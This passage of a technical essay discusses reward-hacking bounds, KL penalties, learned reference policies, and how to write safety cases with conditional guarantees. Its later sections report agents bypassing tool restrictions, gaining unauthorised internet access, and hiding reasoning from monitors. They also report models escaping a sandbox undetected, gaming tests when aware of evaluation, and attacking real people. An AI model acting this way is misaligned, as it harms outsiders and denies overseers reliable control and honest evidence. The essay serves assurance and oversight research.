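A sample can overstate how well a proxy tracks the true reward because it misses rare disasters. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy, except that one action in a million is a disaster with a true reward of −1,000 and an ordinary proxy score. The disasters add 1,000² / 1,000,000 = 1 to the variance of the true reward, which lowers the real correlation to about 0.57. A sample of 100 actions has only a 0.01% chance of including a disaster, so the estimated correlation will almost certainly be about 0.8.

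Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. An engineer could use a network's test error to calculate this bound, but only if the test labels are the true reward. Human ratings may share the faults that the designers are worried about.

### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

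The KL penalty in chatbot training compares the two policies' choices in each state that the new policy visits. The theorem compares the policies' occupancies, which also depend on where those choices lead. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but they can differ greatly for a system that acts over many steps.

Suppose a policy starts in a good state and at each step has a 1% chance of taking an action that moves it permanently to a bad state. If a new policy raises this chance to 2%, the KL divergence between the two policies' action choices is only about 0.004 nats per step. But with γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%. If the proxy mistakenly rewards the bad state, the new policy gains far more than it loses through the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues generalise this example to show that penalising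 divergence between action choices, by almost any measure, can't guarantee that true reward improves.

They tested both kinds of penalty in four simulations and on a small language model. In the traffic simulation, the policy controls a few cars among many human drivers. The proxy includes the average speed of all cars, while the goal is short journeys. Without a penalty, the policy learned to stop a car on an on-ramp, which kept the highway fast and left the cars behind it waiting indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

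| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Optimizing the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy in all five tasks. Adding the χ² penalty on occupancy produced a better one in every task, but Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this. In the language-model task, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers found that a policy could exploit that model too with enough optimization.

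The insulin results also show a gap between the theorem and the trained policy. At the strongest χ² penalty tested, a policy that exactly maximised the objective would do at least as well as the base policy for any r. The trained policies had a median true reward of −113,300, below the base policy's −72,600. The training algorithm only approximates the maximum, and it can't calculate χ² directly. It uses a second network, a discriminator, to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the base policy does, so the guarantee also depends on that network's accuracy.

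### Planning for the worst reward

Liu and colleagues ask how the new policy would do under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. After rescaling, any such reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy. A change of policy can lower the remainder's average by at most √(χ² − g²), where g is the proxy gain. This gives

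true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, the new bound gives a guaranteed gain of 0.46, up from 0.375 with the old one. With g = 0.5, the new bound is −0.12 and the old one is −0.125. Both bounds are zero at g = √((1 − r²)·χ²), so the new bound strengthens existing guarantees but doesn't add any.

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise this worst case. They also trained the discriminator for longer, because they found that policies from the earlier method still visited states and actions that the base policy had not covered. Their main method achieved higher true reward than the earlier one in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but lower in the other three.

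On the worst-case measure, their policies did much better than the earlier ones. For insulin dosing at r = 0.9, the worst case was −1.7 standard deviations, compared with −255. But the base policy scores 0 on this measure, and at their selected values of r, the worst case was also negative for tomatoes (−1.4), the pandemic (−63) and traffic (−268). These figures leave out states and actions that the base policy never visited, and including them could make the figures worse. The evidence that these policies improve on the base policy therefore comes from measuring the true reward in simulation, and the bound alone would not justify deploying any of the four.

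Liu and colleagues chose r for each task by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best worst-case result. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown. Choosing r this way may produce a good policy, but it isn't evidence that the real correlation is that high, so it can't justify assuming that in a guarantee.

### A learned reference policy

A penalty for leaving the reference policy is only as good as that policy. Developers would like to use a trusted person as the reference policy, but a program can't calculate the probability of each action a person might take, so they use a network trained to imitate people instead. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this replacement can remove most of the protection.

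The paper's first example has two outcomes: a person never deletes a certain file, and an imitator deletes it with probability 1%. The divergence KL(person‖imitator) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator scores very well by this measure. A new policy that also deletes the file 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, who never deletes it. A limit of about 4.6 nats on KL(new‖imitator) would even allow a policy that always deletes the file, since that policy's divergence from the imitator is ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

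Ordinary training makes KL(person‖imitator) small. This stops the imitator from giving too little probability to what the person usually does, but hardly limits how much it gives to things the person would never do. The proof needs a limit in the other direction. If the imitator never gives a sequence of actions more than C times the probability that the person gives it, then

KL(new‖person) ≤ KL(new‖imitator) + ln C.

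This follows from the definition of KL divergence and gives a ψ for the learned reference policy. In the example, no finite C exists.

### The theorem about ideal imitators

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that even an ideal imitator can lack this property. Their imitator considers every program that could predict a person's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

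Let E be an event that has never happened before and that a short program can recognise. The argument has four steps:

1. For any program p, there is a longer program p′ that behaves like p until E happens, then searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it.
2. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits whatever p is, so p′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of p.
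3. Until E happens, p and p′ make the same predictions, so data about the person can't change the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the modified programs together hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The divergence from the imitator is then at most Δ·ln 2 nats for the rest of the system's operation, however long that is. If Δ were 30 bits, for example, a limit of 21 nats would allow the policy to imitate people until E and then switch to behaviour that earns nearly maximal reward, even if the people in the training data would never behave that way. This is dangerous if nearly maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the process that assigns the reward, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for a very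 capable system.

Δ depends on the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event and the target level of reward. More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so in practice collecting more data would barely raise the safe limit.

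Replacing KL divergence with another measure doesn't necessarily help. Under a limit on total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtraction, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the reference copies the person perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that the reference would never take.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

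Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model once among the best available. A policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens, which are short pieces of text. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the teacher's total divergence from it could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

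There were three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, of which they discarded one because its policy had collected much less reward. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fit into one episode. The policy used most of its allowance in the first few lines. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages, so continuing used almost none of it. At 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction with less success.

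When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the unmodified model's teaching over the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of pairs and over the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

The limit of 10 nats corresponds to odds of 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy is further from real teachers than from the learned model of teachers, though they did not measure this.

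They also retrained the policies on episodes twice as long with the same limits on total divergence. This halved the average divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same under the 10-nat limit and rose under the 20-nat limit. A developer who sets a limit per token may therefore underestimate how far a policy can move over a long conversation.

### A pessimistic imitator

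The missing property is a limit on how much probability the imitator gives to actions the person avoids. Cohen and colleagues restore it with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible programs and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. If one program gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that it queries a person for help.

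If the set includes a correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. This is ψ with C = 1, so any limit on the divergence from the imitator also limits the divergence from the person. A policy with a finite divergence therefore can't do anything the person would never do. If the threshold for excluding programs is below δ times the correct model's initial weight, the correct model stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

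The guarantee has several drawbacks. An imitator that gives every action a probability of zero satisfies ψ but never acts, so the system needs people available to help. The sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, so requests eventually become rare, but an operator can't work out from this how many to expect in the first year. The correct model's initial weight is unknown and may be tiny, and a lower threshold keeps more programs in the set, which means more disagreement and more requests. Finally, a policy that stays close to human behaviour may miss good strategies that no person would try.

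Nobody can run this imitator, because it considers every program, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. They suggest that several trained networks might replace the set of programs, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Otherwise, even the lowest probability that the networks assign to a harmful action could be too high.

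### Ideal imitators and trained networks

The theorem is about a program that no computer can run, so its relevance depends on whether trained networks also give simple but unprecedented behaviour a meaningful probability. Some clearly give it almost none. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate expert demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robot hand. Each network outputs a mean action and a variance. The variance fell to almost zero in states away from the demonstrations, where an ideal imitator would be less certain.

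The KL penalty then becomes very strong on inputs farthest from the network's training data. If two policies have the same standard deviation σ and their mean actions differ by 0.1, the divergence is 0.1²/(2σ²), which is 0.5 nats for σ = 0.1 and 5,000 for σ = 0.001. The new policy has to copy a poor prediction because its variance is low, and training becomes slow and unstable. The penalty tightly restricts the optimizer in new situations, but it does not make the policy safe, because the predicted action may itself be harmful.

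Rudner and colleagues corrected this overconfidence with Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose variance is larger away from the data, and their policies then learned much better. Cohen and colleagues' argument implies that the same change also gives an optimizer more freedom in unprecedented situations. A designer who makes this change therefore needs some other protection in those situations, such as requests for help.

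Language models are closer to the ideal imitator in this respect, at least in the Mixtral experiment, where a simple and unusual pattern required little KL divergence. But that pattern was silence, which is simple in itself. The theorem needs reward-seeking to be simple because a short program can search for it, and Cohen and colleagues say they have not verified this step in practice. They expect the problem to grow as learning systems become more careful and open-minded. For now, the theorem is a good reason to reject a safety argument that relies on a KL limit alone, but it doesn't predict how a particular trained network will fail.

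### Learning what the grader wants

The bounds treat the policy as whatever maximises the score, so they don't distinguish a policy that has learned a few high-scoring habits from one that acts on what it believes will satisfy the grader, meaning whatever assigns the reward in training. The second kind of policy might exploit reward errors it never encountered in training, and might behave differently when it doesn't expect to be graded.

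In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more strongly favored what the grader would reward. This shows that reinforcement learning can push a model toward its grader's criteria over its users' or developers' wishes, although a single run can't show how common this is or how it would change with safety training.

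If the same grader supplies both the training reward and the test labels used to check the true gain after training, a policy that has learned to score well with that grader will appear to improve on both. Labels for estimating r and for the final test should therefore come from people or measurements that played no part in the training reward.

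## Finding the assumptions that presuppose good behaviour

A test that takes its labels from the training grader relies on the grader being right, which is part of what the test should establish. Many arguments about learned components rest on a similar premise that is believable only if the network already behaves well. Such premises are easy to miss because authors often leave them unstated.

Li and colleagues surveyed how engineers state assumptions about computer-controlled physical systems. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. In each paper they marked the formal claims about the system, the explicit or implicit assumptions behind them, and anything the paper stated about what happens if an assumption fails. This produced 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They left out statements that nobody could ever show to be false,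 such as "the environment behaves reasonably". They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags and sorted the tags into four categories:

| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share of all tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model simplifies the system, how accurate it is, and properties of networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Other agents, people, faults, and fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
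| Physical | Dynamics, actuators, starting states and timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensors and perception | 8.5% |

Two of the four modelling tags concern networks, one for properties such as a Lipschitz constant and one for architecture. The other two make up 35.5% and 14.3% of the total, which leaves about 4% for both network tags, or roughly 25 of 637. Networks are common in such systems, but most papers treat them as ordinary smooth functions. Li and colleagues point out that when one of these guarantees fails, a reader can't tell whether the network was responsible.

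Assumptions about sensors are also rarer than one would expect, given how many guarantees depend on measurements. Li and colleagues cite a clear example, Yang and Ozay's *Safety Control Synthesis for Systems with Missing Measurements* (2021), which proves safety provided that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An operator can check this condition by counting missing measurements.

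The survey's percentages depend on judgement. A broad tag such as "system abstraction" may include assumptions that belong under networks or sensors, and the search terms probably favoured papers on modelling and verification. Authors may also have checked an assumption and then omitted it to save space. Nobody can count assumptions that a paper neither states nor implies, so the 4% does not measure how many are missing.

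Li and colleagues recommend reporting basic figures for each network, such as its Lipschitz constant or operating range. They also recommend benchmarks in which only the network changes, to show whether a guarantee depends on the network. A reviewer can make a similar check on paper by replacing the network with the worst one possible.

### The worst component that fits the evidence

The test has four steps:

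1. List every fact that someone has established about the network, with the evidence for it.
2. Imagine the most harmful function that fits all these facts, and put it in the slot.
3. If the system-level claim still holds, the argument needs nothing more from the network.
4. If the claim fails, write down the weakest premise that would exclude this function, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

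In the two-part rule, the reviewer takes ψ(f) to be "f fits all the evidence". If the evidence is correct, the trained network satisfies this ψ, and the reviewer must then check only whether every other function that satisfies it would also be safe.

Suppose a team tests the crosswind car's network on 10,000 random pairs of readings from the full range, and its deviation from the ideal output is always below 1.25. The team can then be 99% confident that the deviation reaches 1.25 in at most 0.046% of the range. The range is a square with sides of 6.5, so 0.046% of it has the area of a square with sides of about 0.14. The worst function that fits this bound puts its bad outputs where both readings are within 0.07 of zero. The car starts there, so the first output can send it off the road.

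The argument must therefore also assume that the bad readings lie somewhere the car rarely goes. If a verifier has instead proved the bound for the whole range, every function that fits the evidence keeps the car on the road, and the reviewer can turn to the assumptions about the wind and the sensor.

Training is very unlikely to produce the worst function, so the test does not show how likely a failure is. It identifies the premises that the reviewer then has to judge for the actual network. A premise is circular if the only reason to believe it is that the system behaves well. For example, "The readings stay in the tested range" is circular if only the network keeps them there. The premise behind a penalty for deviating from a learned reference policy is also circular if the only reason to trust that policy is that it seems to imitate people well.

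Some premises are hidden in the notation. Writing the network as f(x) assumes that it affects nothing except its output, that the same x always gives the same output, and that x contains no sign of whether someone is running a test. To find these premises, the reviewer has to imagine the worst program in the slot, not just the worst function. Six premises are worth checking in any argument:

| Premise | Wording that may hide it | Worst component that the premise excludes |
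|---|---|---|
| The error bound holds in states that the network brings about | "The error on held-out data is at most η" | One that is accurate on the data and wrong wherever it drives the system |
| The network acts only through its declared output | "The network outputs an acceleration" | One that proposes a safe acceleration and changes the checker's settings |
| The monitor's inputs are independent of the network | "The monitor rejects unsafe proposals" | One that makes its unsafe proposals look safe |
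| Training reached the optimum | "The optimal policy satisfies…" | One that scores well but falls short of the optimum |
| The network stays fixed after testing | "The verified network" | One that passes and is different the next day |
| The network behaves in use as it did under test | "No failures in 10,000 trials" | One that behaves well only in trials |

### States that the network brings about

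Suppose an engineer records the car's readings while the ideal formula is steering, and later tests a network on them. The formula keeps the car within 1.75 of the centre and the sensor errors are at most 0.25, so no reading exceeds 2. Even if the recordings cover every reading up to 2 and the network's deviation never exceeds 1.2 in the test, the proof fails, because with the network steering, the car can reach 1.75 + 1.2 = 2.95 and its readings can reach 3.2. A function could fit all the test evidence and still steer off the road as soon as a reading exceeds 2.

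A reviewer can spot this assumption by asking what controlled the system when the team collected the test data. If a person, an older controller or a random number generator did, the argument assumes that the network will put the system in states similar to those in the data.

The engineer could replace the premise with a proof that covers readings up to 3.2, or with tests of full runs under the network's control, though such tests have the usual limits of a sampled bound. The engineer could also let the ideal formula steer whenever a reading exceeds 2. The formula brings the car to within 1.75 of the centre at the next step, and the network never acts on a reading outside the tested range.

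### Effects outside the declared output

A steering network multiplies and adds numbers and then writes one number to memory, so it is reasonable to treat that number as its only effect. An AI agent produces text that other software carries out, for instance by opening web pages or running commands. The agent can affect anything this software can reach, which may be much more than its designers considered.

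Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases of this on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal in the cases it has found, but they show that an agent may be able to do more with a tool than the tool's restrictions are meant to allow.

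The boundary around the whole system can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An argument that these tests could not harm outsiders because they had no internet access would have had a false premise.

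The failure also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and, in July, reported three incidents. In August they found transcripts that the scan had missed, which led them to a fourth incident, dating from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

To find where a proof assumes good behaviour, a reviewer can imagine that an attacker wrote the component and list everything it could read, change or delay. If an item on the list isn't covered, the proof assumes the component won't do that. Engineers should replace that assumption with a restriction the component can't alter, such as a separate machine that blocks all outside connections. They can test the restriction by trying to connect from inside, without assuming anything about how the model behaves.

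### Monitors that depend on the network

Suppose a network proposes an unsafe acceleration in 1% of decisions, and the gap that the monitor uses is far too large in 1% of decisions. If these errors are independent, they coincide in 0.01% of decisions. If both come from a shared network that processes the camera images, they could coincide in 1% of decisions, which is a hundred times as often. For example, suppose the true gap is 12 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s. The cruise control's checker allows an acceleration of 2 m/s² only if the gap is at least 17.35 m, but it accepts the proposal if the shared network reports a gap of 20 m.

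A reviewer can trace each of the monitor's inputs back to its source. If the path passes through the network, layers the monitor shares with it, or a log the network can write to, the argument assumes independence. A radar that measures the gap separately removes this dependence, though rain might still affect both sensors. If the dependence remains, the engineer has to use the higher figure.

The problem is harder to avoid with AI agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a common arrangement in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The monitored agent writes that reasoning, so the monitor's input is not independent of the agent being monitored.

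凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

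A monitor that reads only the agent's actions does not depend on the agent's reasoning, but it may miss more. AISI tested such a monitor in its weakest simulated sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can reach. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped without an alert in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. An engineer therefore needs evidence of how often the monitor catches a component that is trying to evade it, and of where the monitor's inputs come from.

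### Theorems about the optimum

Words such as "optimal", "converged" and "the minimiser" often indicate that a theorem applies only to an ideal result of training, such as the denoiser with the lowest possible mean squared error. The trained network usually falls short of this ideal. In the worst case consistent with the evidence, it scores well but lacks the property that the theorem proves for the optimum.

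However, a much weaker assumption than optimality may be enough for the proof. Suppose developers train a network to propose low-scoring routes for the planner that adds 10 hours for entering a closed area. With the travel times assumed earlier, the lowest score is at most 6 and every route through a closed area scores at least 11, so any route that scores less than 5 above the minimum avoids closed areas. The engineer can replace the assumption "the network finds the best route" with "the network's route scores below 11", which a program can check for each proposal.

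Laidlaw and colleagues' bound for learned rewards allows a similar replacement. If a team can't show that its trained policy has the highest possible bound, it can try to show that the policy's bound is at least 0, the base policy's score. This requires a reliable estimate of how far the policy has moved from the base policy, but the team no longer has to assume anything about the training algorithm.

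### Networks that change after testing

A proof about last month's network doesn't cover this month's, but a document may refer to both as "the network". Engineers may retrain a network or compress it to fit a smaller processor, and a supplier may update a model that a company uses over the internet. Even if the weights stay the same, different hardware can round numbers differently and change the outputs.

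An agent that saves notes and reads them later may respond to the same request differently next month, even if nobody has updated it. A test that starts with an empty memory covers only early use. The reviewer should treat the notes as part of the input and ask what evidence covers the notes the agent might write.

The reviewer can find the premise by asking how the operator would know that the running network is the one that was tested. A program can compare the digital fingerprints of the two files and halt startup if they differ. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends giving contracts version numbers and updating them as the model, its training data and its operating conditions change.

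The evidence can sometimes still apply after a small update. Suppose a verifier has proved that the car's network deviates from the ideal output by less than 1.2. A new version still satisfies ψ if each of its outputs is within 0.05 of the old version's. But someone has to prove this second bound over the whole range, which may be no easier than verifying the new network from scratch.

### Competence and disposition

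A premise about competence concerns what a network can do, such as estimate a gap to within half a metre, while a premise about disposition concerns which of those things it will do in a given situation. The distinction makes little difference for the crosswind car, because its network receives only two readings, and the same readings produce the same output in a test and on the road. The premise that the network behaves in use as it did under test therefore depends only on whether the test covered the readings that occur on the road.

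A general-purpose model's input may include instructions, files, dates and web pages, any of which can suggest that the model is being tested. The worst component that fits the test results behaves well when its input contains such signs and badly otherwise. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure limit of 0.046% applies to inputs like those in the tests. If every test contained a sign that real use lacks, there is no limit for real use, and a million more tests of the same kind would not provide one.

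Models now often look for signs that they are being tested. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's findings. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost no awareness of tests but nearly matched US models within a few months.

A guarantee based on tests requires a model to behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance and distinguishes it from evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of its audit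 transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the influence was or whether it made the model look safer.

Experiments on how testing affects models' behaviour give mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in comparable real use, at points where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. Test results can therefore make a model look less safe than it is in use.

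They can also make it look safer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and tested the added line on a single task where Fable 5.2 was known to cheat. The line also partly reveals what the benchmark measures, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the stated purpose of a test matters more than the fact that it is a test.

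Evidence of competence can't fill this gap. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A reviewer who had only asked the question would have seen that the model could recognise the harm, and might have wrongly concluded that it would avoid causing it.

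The model also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Anthropic found a similar tendency in its own four incidents, where Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. Good behaviour in such a case is weaker evidence, because the model might act differently if it believed the situation was real.

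Testers can reduce their dependence on this premise by running pairs of tests that differ only in the signs that the model is being tested, and by comparing test results with decisions in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do. Both methods can reveal a difference in behaviour, but neither can rule out a response to some sign that the testers didn't think to vary. To get a guarantee, the engineer has to limit what the model can do, with a checker or a boundary that works whatever the model's disposition.

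### When an assumption is acceptable

A designer might reply that every proof assumes something, so finding an assumption is no objection to an argument. This is true. Even a guarantee that holds for every network may depend on the strength of the brakes. But some assumptions give a reviewer much less reason to accept the conclusion than others. An assumption is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

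- The argument states it.
- Someone can test it without relying on the conclusion.
- Someone would notice if it failed.

"The brakes can slow the car by at least 5 m/s²" can meet all three. An engineer can measure braking on a test track with the network switched off, and the car can compare each actual deceleration with the one it requested. This comparison may not prevent the first accident on a wet road, because it may reveal weak brakes only when the car needs them, but it lets the operator stop relying on the guarantee before the next trip.

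The second condition allows an induction over time steps, like the one for the crosswind car, because each step relies only on earlier ones. It rules out the assumption that the network keeps the car where the network's error is small if the only evidence is that the car has stayed there so far.

"The test environment has no internet access" meets the second condition, because an engineer can try to connect from inside. It failed the third in Anthropic's incidents, where staff discovered one January breach only after finding the missing transcripts in August. An alarm on outgoing connections could have alerted them sooner. For a network's interface, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a component report an "unknown" or degraded status when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on an ordinary output. This helps only with failures the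 component can detect, so it doesn't replace an outside check.

The assumption "the model will not try to leave its environment" is hard to test independently. The main evidence is the model's behaviour in tests, which supports a claim about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A failure might also go unnoticed if the model can influence what its monitor sees. A developer may still have good reasons to think the assumption is likely to be true, such as a long record of real use without a known attempt. That record can support an estimate of the risk, but it can't replace a proved condition, because a model that never had a suitable opportunity would have the same record.

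## Presenting a conditional guarantee in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim such as "the reactor leaves its limits in at most 1 run in 200" and divides it into narrower claims. An argument explains why each claim follows from the ones below it, and evidence such as a proof or a test report supports the narrowest claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. It also identifies a missing argument in one framework for AI models, where evidence directly supports the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and nothing explains why that evidence would be enough.

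Most arguments in safety cases rest on judgement, such as whether a set of tests was thorough enough. When the central claim is a theorem, a proof assistant can check the deduction from premises to conclusion. The remaining doubt is about the premises, so they deserve most of the space. A safety case that cites a theorem for "the reactor never leaves its limits" without stating how accurate the network must be omits the premise most likely to be wrong.

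### Where the theorem fits in existing frameworks

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the safety argument for a learned component. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Each stage has a template for part of the argument. In a specified system, ψ is a safety requirement on the component, and the proof or tests that the network satisfies ψ belong in the verification stage. AMLAS takes the wider system's safety requirements as given, so the proof that ψ is enough to meet them belongs in the system's safety case.

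In 2021 the British consultancy Adelard produced templates that cover more of the system. They address hazard analysis, a safety monitor around a learned component, the component itself, changes to the system over time, and defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised 2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, ask how much "credit" a safety case should take for the learned component. The options range from none, where guards and backups around the component provide all the assurance, to full reliance on the component behaving well. A safety case for the cruise control with a checker takes no credit for the network that chooses the acceleration. One for the chemical reactor's approximate predictive controller takes a lot, because the controller's theorem holds only if the network is accurate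 at every step.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards. Critical systems often have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and testing alone can't establish such a rate, because showing it with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion tests without a failure. Engineers normally also rely on a thorough understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for trained networks. This objection is weaker when a verifier has proved ψ for every input, because the proof doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. It applies fully to the reactor, where the evidence about the network comes from samples.

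A guard is not always available. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a self-driving car's guard may itself need machine learning to see other vehicles. They suggest guarding that guard with a simpler one, and so on until the last guard is conventionally engineered. For the reactor, checking the network's output directly would mean running the optimizer, which takes about seven control steps. The safety case therefore has to rely on the network and show how far that reliance is justified.

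### From "never" to a rate

Either every premise holds during a run or at least one fails. This gives a limit on the chance of harm:

chance of harm ≤ chance that a premise is false + chance of harm when all premises hold.

The chance that at least one of several premises is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false. This is the union bound, and it holds even if the premises aren't independent.

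The reactor's theorem guarantees that the system never leaves its limits if the network's error never exceeds η. Suppose the error stays within η in all 10,000 test runs, and the team uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of runs where it doesn't. The team can then claim in the safety case that the reactor leaves its limits in at most 1.5% of runs. It can't claim that this never happens, because the theorem doesn't apply to runs where the error exceeds η. The exact formula for the same tests lowers the bound to 0.046%, but the team can still only claim a maximum rate.

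If a team wants credit for runs in which the reactor stays within its limits despite a larger error, it needs separate evidence about those runs.

### A model entry

The following entry is for the reactor that Hertneck and colleagues studied, where a neural network imitates a model predictive controller. The test results are theirs, but the owners, monitors and responses are examples of what an operator might write.

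- Claim: the reactor leaves its limits in at most 1 run in 200.
- Theorem: if a run starts in a state with a valid plan, and the network's output is within 0.0051 of the optimizer's at every step, the modelled reactor stays within its limits.

Each premise is a claim of its own:

| Premise | Evidence | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Start: a valid plan exists | The optimizer finds one | This run |
| Network error: at most 0.0051 at every step | About 45 violations in 34,980 simulated runs, so at most 0.18% of runs with 99% confidence | Starting states drawn as in the tests, one fixed target |
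| Model: the real reactor behaves as modelled | None yet | To be set by plant trials |
| Sensors: the measured state is accurate | Calibration records | Until the next calibration is due |
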